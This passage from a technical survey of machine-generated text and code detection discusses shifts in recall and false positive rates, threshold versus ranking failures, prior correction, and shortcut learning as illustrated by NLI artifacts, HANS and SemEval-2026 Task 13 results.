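Wang and colleagues report that recall is below 0.5 whenever BLOOMz is on one side of the split, but their detailed results include exceptions. RoBERTa, another fine-tuned encoder, detected 55% to 65% of the BLOOMz abstracts after training on other generators, and over 99% of the other generators' abstracts after training on BLOOMz. On Wikipedia articles, its performance hardly dropped in either direction. Whether recall collapses therefore depends on the particular model and training set, and can't be predicted just from knowing that a generator is new.

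Precision alone would not have shown the drop. Wang and colleagues trained an SVM (a classifier that separates classes with a wide-margin boundary) on ChatGPT abstracts, using stylistic features. Its precision was 100% on all four generators, but its recall fell from 100% on ChatGPT to 42% on GPT-3.5 and 25% on BLOOMz.

### What decides the direction

In the ELECTRA table, the false positive rate f barely moves because the human abstracts come from the same source in every row. When only the generator changes, the human class stays as it was in training, so any loss has to appear in recall. When the domain changes, the human class changes too, and f can rise or fall by any amount.

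*MAGE* (2023) tests a detector on both unseen generators and unseen domains, using ten sources of human writing, from news to Reddit stories, and the output of 27 language models. It fine-tunes Longformer, an encoder that can read long texts, repeatedly holding out one family of generators or one domain. With nothing held out, recall on machine text was 98% and the false positive rate was 17%. On unseen generators, recall fell to 90% and the false positive rate stayed at 17%. On unseen domains, recall was 99% but the false positive rate rose to 62%.

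A new domain can also make a detector miss machine-written text instead of over-flagging. In *M4*, Wang and colleagues trained an SVM on features borrowed from fake-news detection, with GPT-3.5 as the generator. After training on Wikipedia, it flagged 93% of the machine-written text on the how-to site WikiHow and about 53% of the human-written text. After training on arXiv abstracts, it caught 0.2% of the machine-written text on Wikipedia. The features and the generator were the same both times, but the new texts fell differently relative to the boundary fitted to the training domain.

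The *MAGE* results suggest how that works for fine-tuned encoders. *MAGE* used an untuned Longformer to measure perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. Machine-written text generally has low perplexity, and the human texts that the detector wrongly flagged had perplexity about as low as that of the machine texts it flagged correctly. If a new domain contains predictable human prose, such as short news summaries, a detector that relies on predictability will flag it. In a domain full of unusual machine text, the detector would instead mistake machine text for human writing.

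The class mix in training might also cause the gap in recall between human and machine text, since *MAGE*'s training data has about two and a half machine texts for every human one. When *MAGE* retrained the detector on equal numbers of each and tested it on familiar sources, the gap shrank, but recall was still lower on human text (85%) than on machine text (93%).

Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, on ChatGPT output and human news in a single language, and averaged five training runs. The model trained on Urdu news flagged practically everything in the other languages, while the model trained on Indonesian news flagged almost nothing in Urdu. On English text, the Indonesian runs had a mean F1 of 37% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is possible only if some runs scored near zero and others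 scored high.

Models that haven't been fine-tuned can under-flag machine-written code. Berdichevsky and colleagues asked general-purpose models to label Task 13 snippets. Qwen3-32B found only 24% of the machine-written ones and Qwen2.5-72B only 3.5%, both with high precision. So the over-flagging in fine-tuned Task 13 detectors comes from training on contest solutions, not from the task itself.

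The reasoning about which class changes also applies outside detection. In named-entity recognition, a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in running text. Ordinary words, the negative class, are much the same in most sources, but a new source brings new names, which are the positive class. A model that has partly memorised the names in its training data should therefore lose recall on unseen names while keeping most of its precision. An overall score on a test set that repeats many training names would hide this loss, so it makes sense to report recall separately for names that never occur in training.

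### A misplaced threshold or a lost ranking

Precision, recall and F-score all describe a detector at one threshold. The detector gives each text a score, and whether moving the threshold can repair its performance depends largely on whether machine texts still tend to score higher than human ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on π. If it stays high on new data while precision or recall collapses, the detector still ranks the texts well but the threshold is in the wrong place. If AUROC collapses too, no threshold will work well.

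*MAGE*'s detector is mostly a case of the wrong threshold. On unseen domains, where it flagged 62% of human texts, its AUROC was still 0.93, against 0.99 on familiar data. The team then chose a new threshold using 0.1% of the in-domain data, which came to four texts for one of the domains. They averaged the thresholds from their ten held-out-domain classifiers and applied the average everywhere. In the table, each pair is recall on machine text followed by the false positive rate:

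| Test data | AUROC | Original threshold | Moved threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen generators | 0.95 | 90% / 17% | 89% / 14% |
| Unseen domains | 0.93 | 99% / 62% | 81% / 17% |
| Four new sources, with GPT-4 as generator | 0.94 | 99% / 48% | 84% / 11% |
| The same texts after paraphrasing | 0.75 | 82% / 48% | 37% / 11% |

Moving the threshold brought f on unseen domains back to 17%, its level on familiar data, but lowered recall by 18 points. That drop in recall is the part of the loss caused by worse ranking. The adjustment has a small leak, because the average threshold for unseen domains was calculated using a few labelled texts from each of them. The GPT-4 row is better evidence, because its news, dialogue, medical and film-review sources were not among the ten domains. The average of the two classes' recalls still rose there, from 76% to 87%.

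For the last row, the team had a language model rewrite every text sentence by sentence, and counted all the rewritten texts as machine-generated, including those that began as human writing. AUROC fell to 0.75. With the threshold that had rescued its performance on the original texts, the detector now missed 63% of the machine-generated texts, and the average of the two classes' recalls fell from 67% to 63%. A better threshold might exist, but none could restore the original performance with a ranking that poor.

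*MAGE* dates from 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed its generators and encoder. Its distinction between thresholds and rankings has held up in the 2026 competition, as the threshold results below show, but the competition has no equivalent of its finding that four texts are enough.

*MAGE* averages its AUROC for unseen domains over tests on one domain at a time, so the figure doesn't measure how well the detector ranks texts from mixed domains, where a single threshold has to work. If human news texts typically score 0.6 and human film reviews 0.2, the ranking may be excellent within each domain but poor across the two, because a machine-written review can score below a human news article. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports a fall in AUROC from 0.999 on validation data to 0.851 on test data, but the test figure may come from the final yes-or-no labels alone, which would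 leave the underlying ranking unmeasured. Calculated that way, the paper's test recall of 0.938 and false positive rate of 0.240 imply an AUROC of 0.849. The inconsistencies in its other test figures are a further reason not to rely on this one.

### Correcting for a known change in class shares

If nothing but the class shares has changed, a formula gives the correct threshold without any labelled data from the new source. Suppose the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the snippets with a score of 0.8 really are machine-written. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a snippet x is machine-written are the prior odds, π/(1−π), multiplied by how much more probable x is as machine code than as human code. Label shift leaves that second factor alone. So the corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by

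w = [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

For Task 13, w is 0.287/1.096, or about 0.26. Multiplying every snippet's odds by w and keeping the 0.5 threshold has the same effect as raising the threshold on the original scores to 1/(1 + w), or about 0.79.

In practice nobody tells the user what π_new is, but unlabelled data can reveal it if the assumption holds. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed starting from the training share, correcting all the scores, taking their average as a new estimate of the share, and repeating until the estimate settles. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) used the detector's errors on validation data instead. If m is the share of new snippets that the detector flags, then m = πr + (1−π)f, and solving for π gives

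π = (m − f) / (r − f)

If a detector has recall r = 0.99 and false positive rate f = 0.01 on validation data and flags 22.9% of the new data, then 22.3% of the new data is machine-written, provided r and f have not changed.

The same formula fails for Team Duo's detector because its false positive rate was much higher on the test sample than in validation. The detector flagged 88.7% of the sample. With a validation recall of 0.99 and false positive rate of 0.01, the formula estimates that (0.887 − 0.01)/0.98, or 89.5%, of the sample is machine-written, when the true share is 22.3%. The correction would treat machine-written code as more common than in training and lower the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.11, so the detector would flag even more of the sample. The iterative method starts from the same inflated scores, so it would err in the same direction.

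Prior correction assumes that P(x given y) stays fixed, which is false by definition in a new domain. It also needs calibrated scores, but fine-tuning reduces training loss by pushing a classifier's probabilities toward 0 and 1. When nearly all its scores on unfamiliar text are above 0.99, moving the threshold to 0.79 changes almost nothing. Prior correction suits a detector that moves between two courses with similar assignments and different amounts of cheating. For Task 13, it is more useful to compare the estimated π with whatever is known about the data from other sources. An estimate that 90% of the code in ordinary GitHub repositories is machine-written would strongly suggest that the detector has failed.

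### What moving the threshold achieved on Task 13

Several Task 13 teams moved their thresholds anyway. Skurla and colleagues fixed theirs at a probability of 1.0, a rule they carried over from an earlier competition. *Bitzkrieg at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues, 2026) applied a percentile-based calibration to two fine-tuned CodeBERT models. Khamitov searched for the best threshold for an SVM on features of the code's syntax tree, and Yotkova and colleagues tuned a logistic regression on comment features.

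| System | Change | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skurla and colleagues: Gemma-3-27B | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.480 | 0.698 |
| Skurla and colleagues: CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.542 | 0.646 |
| Skurla and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.545 | 0.638 |
| Skurla and colleagues: CodeGemma-7B | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.596 | 0.644 |
| Skurla and colleagues: CodeLlama-70B | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.548 | 0.564 |
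| Thenmozhi D. and colleagues: two CodeBERT models | Percentile-based | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Khamitov: SVM on syntax-tree features | Default to 2.15 | 0.314 (sample) | 0.549 (sample) |
| Yotkova and colleagues: logistic regression | 0.5 to 0.65, with separate scaling by length | 0.632 | 0.646 |

A gain in this table is not necessarily evidence of detection ability. Even uninformative scores can reach 0.5, the ceiling for guessing derived in the previous section, if the threshold happens to flag the right share of snippets. Team Duo's detector scored 0.273, and flagging 22% of the snippets at random would beat it by more than 0.2. The part of a score above 0.5 is therefore better evidence of detection ability.

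At the default threshold of 0.5, Gemma-3-27B scored 0.480 and came last of the eight models that Skurla and colleagues compared. At a threshold of 1.0 it came first, and they submitted it. The model ranked the snippets in the same order at both thresholds. A team that compared base models only at 0.5 would have discarded the best one. Gains from moving the threshold ranged from 0.22 for Gemma to 0.02 for CodeLlama-70B, so the threshold was the main problem for some models and a minor one for others.

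A classifier's probability can reach a threshold of 1.0 only because computers round it. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding to 1 takes odds of tens of millions to one, but much lower odds are enough in the shorter formats common in large models. The rule therefore flags only snippets whose probability rounds to 1, and it may behave differently on other hardware settings. It is far stricter than the 0.79 threshold that prior correction recommends, and the fact that it helped is further evidence that the shift in class shares was not the main problem. Its advantage is that it requires no tuning data.

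Khamitov's gain is the largest in the table and the least reliable. The threshold of 2.15 is a distance from the boundary on the SVM's own scale, not a probability. The thesis does not state which data Khamitov used to search for it. It was probably the labelled test sample, because the thesis presents the thresholds as the ones that improve out-of-distribution performance, and the model's validation score was already 0.963, which left little reason to move the threshold so far. On the full test the tuned system scored 0.467, below the 0.5 that well-chosen guessing achieves. If the untuned system would also have scored about 0.31 there, roughly two-thirds of the gain carried over. The change in class shares does not explain the untuned score of 0.314. With recall at 0.963 for both classes, that change alone would have lowered the score by only about 0.015.

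A percentile rule usually sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the new snippets gets flagged. It uses only the ranking of the snippets, not their probabilities, so overconfidence doesn't affect it, but it does need a guess about π. If the guess is exactly right, the number of flagged snippets equals the number of machine-written ones, so precision and recall are equal. Thenmozhi D. and colleagues raised their macro-F1 from 0.47 to 0.56 this way without retraining, which is a little above the guessing ceiling. Their CodeBERT models evidently ranked new snippets somewhat better than chance.

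Using a single threshold for all languages is also a restriction, because a model's scores may run higher in one language than in another. *COODetect at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Creo, Nair and colleagues, 2026) therefore standardises scores within each language, subtracting that language's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It also fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the scores as a blend of bell curves. The system uses lexical, structural and symbolic features rather than a fine-tuned encoder, and it scored 0.602 against 0.305 for the organisers' baseline. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the normalisation, since the features also differ from the baseline's. If most of the JavaScript snippets are machine-written and few of the Go snippets are, subtracting each language's average also removes part of the score difference between machine-written and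 human-written code.

Ispas and Nisioi, whose CodeBERT scored 0.737, put the most work into their threshold. They trained models that each left out one of the three training languages, then searched 99 candidate thresholds for the one with the best macro-F1 on the left-out languages. They also found the best threshold for 1,000 difficult training examples that a logistic regression had misclassified. The final threshold is the average of the two, with separate thresholds for languages that a rule-based detector recognises. They justify this partly by saying that the test set may have a different class mix. But the training data is about half machine-written within each language, so the scores on left-out languages do not reflect the class mix of a test set that is 22% machine-written. They can capture how scores drift in an unfamiliar language, which is probably more valuable. Ispas and Nisioi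 did not measure the effect of the thresholds separately from the rest of their training recipe, so the 0.737 cannot be credited to the thresholds.

Yotkova and colleagues provide the clearest negative result. They sorted snippets into three groups by number of lines and, for each group, chose the threshold that worked best on the validation set. This improved validation scores a good deal, but the gains did not carry over consistently to the test set, where the tuned logistic regression in the table gained only 0.014 over the default. This is expected from the argument so far, since validation data can show where the boundary between short human and short machine solutions lies in contest code, but not where it lies in a research script or a PHP page. Tuning three thresholds instead of one also allowed a closer fit to the contest code.

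Another of their thresholds, on the share of text-like lines in a snippet, did better because they chose it cautiously. A threshold of 0.008 maximised the difference between recall and false positive rate on the training data, but they set it at 0.3, where the rule flags 10.3% of machine-written snippets and 0.1% of human-written ones. The ratio r/f is then about 100, and with a machine share of 22.3% the identity gives a precision of about 97%. Even if f were ten times higher on the test data, precision would still be about 75%. The rule misses most machine-written code, but together with their other hand-written rule it raised the full-test score of their decision tree from 0.656 to 0.674.

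## Finding the cues the model relies on

Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector that ranks new snippets no better than chance. Such a detector probably relied on a shortcut to separate the training classes, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training sources but not in others. To judge whether a model will work elsewhere, we need to know which cues it uses and whether they still predict the label in the new data.

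### How a shortcut wins during training

Suppose two scripts collected the files for a code detector and, by accident, 99% of the machine-written files end with a blank line but only 1% of the human-written files do. The two classes are the same size. In a new domain, half of the files in each class end with a blank line.

At the start of fine-tuning, the classifier gives each label a probability of about 0.5. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it starts at about ln 2, or 0.693, per example. Each example changes the parameters in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label, which is about 0.5 at first. Nearly all examples change the parameters that respond to the blank line in the same direction, so the model learns this cue quickly. A real difference in style, such as how people and models name variables,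 looks different in every file, so the changes it causes are spread over many parameters and partly cancel.

Once the model answers by the blank line with a probability of 0.99, the average loss is

−0.99·ln 0.99 − 0.01·ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056

The loss is now 92% lower than at the start. Its gradient with respect to the model's logit has a magnitude of 0.01 for 99 of every 100 examples and 0.99 for the one exception, where the cue points to the wrong label. The average is about 0.02, a twenty-fifth of its starting value, and the model can learn anything else only from this remaining gradient. A batch of 32 examples has a 72% chance of containing no exceptions.

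Longer training may not fix this. Suppose the files also contain a genuine signal that is right 90% of the time in every domain, and that its errors are independent of the blank line's. In the training data, the odds of being right are 99 to 1 for the blank line and 9 to 1 for the genuine signal, so when the two disagree, the odds are 11 to 1 that the blank line is right. The most accurate possible classifier for the training distribution therefore always follows the blank line, whatever the genuine signal indicates.

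| Classifier | Validation accuracy | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line and genuine signal, combined optimally | 99% | 50% |
| Genuine signal only | 90% | 90% |

The validation files came from the same two scripts as the training files, so a developer who picks the checkpoint with the higher validation score picks the one that fails on new data. A model that uses only the blank line is still 99% confident when it is wrong, so its loss in the new domain is 2.31, more than three times the loss from giving each label a probability of 50%.

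### Hypotheses that gave away the label

Some of the best-documented shortcuts come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true (entailment), one that was possibly true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). MultiNLI (MNLI) was built in a similar way, with premises from several genres.

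Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-count classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can judge whether a sentence follows from a premise they haven't seen, so the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common answer. On SNLI it was right 67.0% of the time, against 34.3% for the most common answer. On MNLI it was right 53.9% of the time, against 35.4%.

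The workers' habits left patterns in the text that Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. To write a contradiction, workers often added a negation, so "nobody" and "no" became strong signs of that label. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or purpose, which made it longer. For an entailment, they replaced specifics with general words. In the example in SNLI's instructions, two dogs in a field became "animals outdoors", and both words were among the strongest markers of entailment.

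The hypothesis-only classifier also got 52.3% right on MNLI's second test set, which contains genres absent from training. The shortcut still worked because crowd workers had written those hypotheses in the same way as the training ones. So a test set can look like a new domain and still contain the accidental cues that make a shortcut work.

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of the three NLI models they tested, DIIN, scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The easy examples therefore inflated its overall score, but 72.7% is still about twice the score for guessing, so DIIN must also have used the premise. Other NLI datasets had the same problem. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019),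 Poliak and colleagues had found that, on six of ten NLI datasets, hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common answer.

Deleting the easy examples can create a new artifact. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue that the label is not contradiction.

### HANS, a test built against one suspicion

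A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect a cue that depends on both sentences, such as how many words they share. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models treat any hypothesis as true if all of its words appear in the premise. That rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". They also suspected two narrower versions of the rule, one for hypotheses that are unbroken stretches of the premise and one for hypotheses that are complete phrases or clauses within it.

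In MNLI's training data, the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of words from the premise is right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a second simple rule would cover them.

The test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. For each of the three rules, there are five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make every sentence plausible, and used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI's training set, so a model could not fail just because a verb was unfamiliar.

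McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84.1% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other researchers had already found BERT good at grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the failure to MNLI, which did too little to train the model to use that ability.

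People did not make the same mistakes. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, with almost the same accuracy on both labels, and three linguists got 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%, and retrained BERT. It now did very well on HANS, while its MNLI score moved only from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two versions of BERT therefore scored almost the same on MNLI despite behaving in opposite ways on HANS. The fix was partly superficial, though. When the added data left out passive sentences that entail their hypothesis, BERT got 0% on those sentences, probably because it had learned from the remaining examples that passive premises never entail their hypothesis.

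### How newer models do on HANS

These results are from 2019. Large models have since improved a great deal on HANS, although small ones still struggle. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models with 7 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. The models did poorly with no examples in the prompt and much better with one, and gains levelled off at about ten. The largest models scored substantially higher on HANS than on ANLI, a harder NLI test on which none exceeded 70%. Almost none of the HANS text appeared in the pre-training data the team checked, so memorised answers do not explain the improvement.

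Model size affected performance on HANS. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on two trillion tokens, and the one with 8 billion parameters never rose above chance. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a prompted model with one billion parameters, got 52.3%, and amplifying the parts of the network that handle certain grammatical dependencies raised this only to 54.9%.

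A prompted model hasn't been fine-tuned on MNLI, so its HANS score doesn't show what fine-tuning would do to it. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) took Llama-2-7B classifiers fine-tuned on MNLI and trained them further on model-generated examples. Among examples with full word overlap, 90% are entailments in MNLI and 92% were in the generated data, and the further training did not consistently lower HANS accuracy. They then selected generated examples so that every entailment had full overlap and no other example did. After training on these, accuracy dropped towards zero on the HANS cases where full overlap does not mean entailment.

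That experiment changed the cue's reliability directly, so it is good evidence that training data can cause a shortcut in a modern generative model as well as in BERT. It also suggests that a few exceptions in the training data matter. (Scores on HANS can also vary between training runs of the same model, which the next section takes up.)

### Candidate cues in the machine-written code data

Participants in SemEval-2026 Task 13 found several patterns in the training data that a model could use as shortcuts. Programming language alone is not one of them, because Berdichevsky and colleagues' label counts are nearly balanced within each of the three languages.

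A clear example is the stray line naming a programming language, which Yotkova and colleagues used for one of their rules. They trace it to Markdown, a text format in which chatbots mark the start of a code block with the language's name. The leftovers seem to come from only a few generators. The five leak rates they list by model, meaning the share of a model's snippets with Markdown formatting, fall between 36% and 87%. A cue found in 1% of the data can add at most about one percentage point to validation accuracy, so it cannot explain scores of 0.99.

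Yotkova and colleagues exploited such leftovers, while Ispas and Nisioi treated Markdown fences, the marks around a code block, as leakage and deleted them before training. The teams' final scores don't show which approach was better because the two systems differ in almost everything else.

Yotkova and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their encoders separated the classes by indentation habits, which are informative in Python and much less so in C# or JavaScript. One result from Khamitov counts against Python habits as the whole explanation. The ModernBERT model whose score fell to 0.243 was trained on a subset of 60,000 snippets split equally among the languages, so only a third were Python. Khamitov also planned to compare raw code with a version stripped of comments and irregular whitespace, which would have tested formatting cues directly, but the thesis reports no result.

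Length is the clearest case of an unstable cue. Ispas and Nisioi give the average number of characters per snippet:

| Language | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 442 | 1,027 |
| C++ | 1,943 | 1,254 |
| Java | 2,716 | 1,409 |

Machine-written Python is more than twice as long as human-written Python, but in C++ and Java, machine-written code is shorter. Because 91.5% of the validation set is Python, a rule that was always right in Python and always wrong in C++ and Java would still score 91.5%. Fine-tuned detectors do far better on C++ and Java than such a rule would, so if they use length, they must apply a different rule to each language. Kupfer and colleagues found some support for this in their fine-tuned ModernBERT, whose embeddings group human-written code by programming language. The training data doesn't determine which rule such a model would apply to Go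 or PHP.

Test snippets are longer on average than even the machine-written Python in training. A detector that learned from the Python data to treat longer code as machine-written, and applied that rule to every snippet, would flag too much human-written code. Fine-tuned CodeBERT models made this error, which suggests they may rely on length, but many other cues would produce the same error.

### Partial inputs and simple classifiers

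We cannot tell from a list of regularities in the data which ones a model uses. Four kinds of test help, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort.

A partial-input baseline gives a classifier only part of each example, as Gururangan and colleagues did with the hypothesis. If the classifier beats guessing, that part carries information about the label. In the ablations for *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, a UniXcoder that read only 64 tokens of each snippet still scored 0.946 on validation data, against 0.993 with 512 tokens. A few lines of code are therefore enough to classify most of the validation set. The team ran these ablations only on validation data, so they don't show whether the cue in those lines also works in new languages.

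The baseline has to train on the partial input. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet trained on full MNLI pairs and then had to classify hypotheses without their premises. They scored between 35.2% and 35.5%, the same as always giving the most common label, and the paper takes this as a sign that they do not exploit artifacts. But a model that has never seen an input without a premise may give all such inputs one label and get the same score. Gururangan and colleagues' 53.9% shows that the hypotheses alone contain information about the label.

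A developer can go a step further by training a shallow classifier only on suspected cues, which shows how much of the validation score those cues account for. Khamitov trained a linear classifier on the frequencies of short character and word sequences. It scored 0.970 on validation data and 0.300 on the labelled test sample. Models using 53 to 58 hand-made formatting statistics, such as line length and whitespace, scored about 0.968 on validation data and at most 0.380 on the test sample. These systems have no understanding of code, yet they nearly match CodeBERT's validation score, and their scores fall sharply on the test sample, as CodeBERT's does.

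So surface cues are enough for a near-perfect validation score on Task 13. Khamitov goes further and concludes that the neural models collapsed because of shortcut learning. This is the most likely explanation, but two models with equal scores can use different cues. Comparing their mistakes would be a better check. If CodeBERT and the character-sequence model wrongly flag the same human-written snippets far more often than expected from their separate error rates, they probably share a cue.

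### Removing a cue, and challenge sets

A developer can test whether a trained model depends on a cue by removing the cue from the test inputs and scoring the model again. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI got 87.8% right on normal inputs. With all the nouns deleted, it kept 72% of its advantage over guessing, which works out to about 73% accuracy. Most of these pairs seem impossible to judge properly without nouns. Prompted general-purpose models kept less of theirs: 56% for GPT-4o, 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 36% for Mistral Large 3.

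This fits the idea that fine-tuning taught RoBERTa patterns specific to MNLI, although the grammar and negation words that remain after the deletion also carry some legitimate information. The difference disappears on ANLI, a dataset collected specifically to make strong models fail. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 24% of its advantage, and the prompted models kept between 23% and 26%.

Deleting words also makes the input unusual, and a model can react to that rather than to the missing cue. When the nouns were deleted, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the MNLI pairs, up from 38%. Its accuracy fell by 28.2 points, or 20.9 after correcting for this shift towards one answer. A developer who removes comments from code should therefore also delete an equal amount of other text at random in a separate test and compare the two drops in accuracy.

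Removing the cue before training instead tests whether the model can do well without it. *LLMSniffer* (2026) describes a detector built on GraphCodeBERT whose main improvement came from combining three changes, one of which was removing comments. The paper's explanation is that comments contain superficial signs of authorship. Khamitov's best detector used only comments. These findings are compatible because the LLMSniffer ablation used the GPTSniffer data, which is much narrower than Task 13's test set, and a cue can be a distraction in one dataset but the best available signal across many.

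Challenge sets such as HANS require the most work of these tests, because someone has to suspect a specific cue and then build examples in which it gives the wrong answer. They also give the clearest result, because a model that follows the cue must fail on a known subset. For Task 13, such a set could contain heavily commented human code and machine-written code without comments, or long human and short machine-written Python. It would miss any cue its builders had not thought of. The failure rate on a challenge set also does not estimate the failure rate in use, because the builders decide how often the cue misleads. A good score after training on similar examples is also weak evidence, as BERT's 0% on the withheld passives shows.

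### Shallow cues that transfer

The Task 13 results do not support the conclusion that shallow cues are the problem and that a detector should look at deeper properties of the code. Yotkova and colleagues' two-level decision tree uses only two comment ratios. Khamitov's comment detector extracts the comments, embeds them with a general-purpose sentence model that was not built for code, and applies a linear classifier. The table compares both detectors with fine-tuned models on the full test set.

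| Detector | What it reads | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' CodeBERT baseline | Code and comments | 0.305 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Code and comments | 0.450 |
| Khamitov: comment embeddings | Comments only | 0.638 |
| Yotkova and colleagues: two-level tree | Two comment ratios | 0.656 |
| Yotkova and colleagues: the tree with hand-written rules | Two comment ratios and surface patterns | 0.674 |
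| Ispas and Nisioi: four fine-tuned code models | Code and comments | 0.669 to 0.737 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues: Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned | Code and comments | 0.789 |

A decision tree with two ratios as its input beat a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that scored 0.991 on validation data. More flexible classifiers did worse than the tree on the same ratios, and a small neural network scored 0.603. Adding encoder embeddings to the hand-made features did not help either.

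A cue is useful, rather than a shortcut, if it transfers to new data. Used alone as a detector, a cue has a recall r and a false positive rate f, and it transfers if r/f stays on the same side of 1, and far enough from it, in the new data. Length fails this test between Python and Java. The stray language line passes, even though it is superficial, because chatbots use Markdown whatever the programming language.

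Comments pass for a similar reason. Khamitov observes that models write wordy, instructional comments regardless of the language or the generator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) provides independent evidence from Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. A classifier trained on short character sequences in comments was tested on ten unseen competitions, all from before ChatGPT. It scored only 1.7% of the human-written notebooks above 0.5, compared with 87% to 96% of the model-generated solutions. Because the competitions were all on one platform, this is a weaker test of transfer than Task 13's.

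The fine-tuned encoders also had access to the comments, but the numerical example explains why they may have made little use of them. A logistic regression on three simple ratios, two of them about comments, scored 0.648 on validation data, compared with 0.970 for character sequences. At those accuracies, the odds of being right are about 2 to 1 for the weaker cue and 32 to 1 for the stronger one. A model that fits the training distribution will follow the stronger cue almost whenever the two conflict, even though only the weaker cue remains as useful on the test set.

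*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports two errors that fit this account. The detector labelled a terse human-written function without comments as machine-written, and a GPT-4 function with wordy inline comments as human-written. A detector that relied on comments would probably have classified both correctly.

Both code and comments carry useful signal. In *From Tokens to Files* (2026), a detector built on a small code model reached an AUROC of 0.838 on whole files, 0.787 on the comments alone and 0.744 on the code alone. The best fine-tuned models in the table also clearly beat every comment-based detector, which points the same way. A later section covers the training methods that the teams behind these models used to try to keep them from relying on cues specific to the training data.

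A detector that relies on comments may also wrongly flag researchers' code, because researchers often write long explanatory comments. Khamitov's detector represents every file without comments as the same empty text, so all such files get the same label, and anyone can evade the detector by deleting the comments.

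## Checking whether the validation score can still rank models

A validation score of 0.99 can be a poor predictor of performance on new data and still help a developer choose between models, checkpoints and settings, provided that those with higher validation scores also score higher on new data. Most model development relies on this assumption. On Task 13, it holds in a few comparisons and fails badly in others.

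### Three models from one recipe

Berdichevsky and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen models of different sizes in the same way, so their scores are unusually easy to compare. The table also includes the Qwen3-32B checkpoint they submitted to the competition before finding a better one.

| Model | Validation macro-F1 | Errors on 100,000 validation snippets | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.991 | about 900 | 0.450 |
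| Qwen3-32B | 0.994 | 601 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.996 | about 400 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3-32B, submitted checkpoint | 0.989 | about 1,100 | 0.730 |

The validation differences are tiny but real. A score p on n independent examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 0.991 and 100,000 examples is about 0.0003. The 0.003 between the 8B and 32B models is almost eight times the standard error of their difference. (On a validation set of 1,000 examples, the same difference would disappear in the noise.)

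In the top three rows, the models rank in the same order on validation and test data, but the sizes of the differences don't match. Going from 8B to 32B adds 0.003 on validation and 0.310 on test, while going from 32B to 72B adds 0.002 on validation and 0.029 on test. A developer who sees only the validation column cannot tell which step greatly improves the test score.

With the bottom row included, the validation and test rankings also disagree. The submitted 32B checkpoint scores lower than the 8B model on validation but 0.28 higher on test. Because the range of validation scores is so narrow, Berdichevsky and colleagues don't draw strong conclusions from them across models and use them only to choose between checkpoints. The two 32B checkpoints are consistent with that use, since the one with the better validation score also did better on test. But the team also observed that more aggressive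 training improved in-distribution scores and hurt test scores, so choosing the learning rate by validation score would have led to the wrong one.

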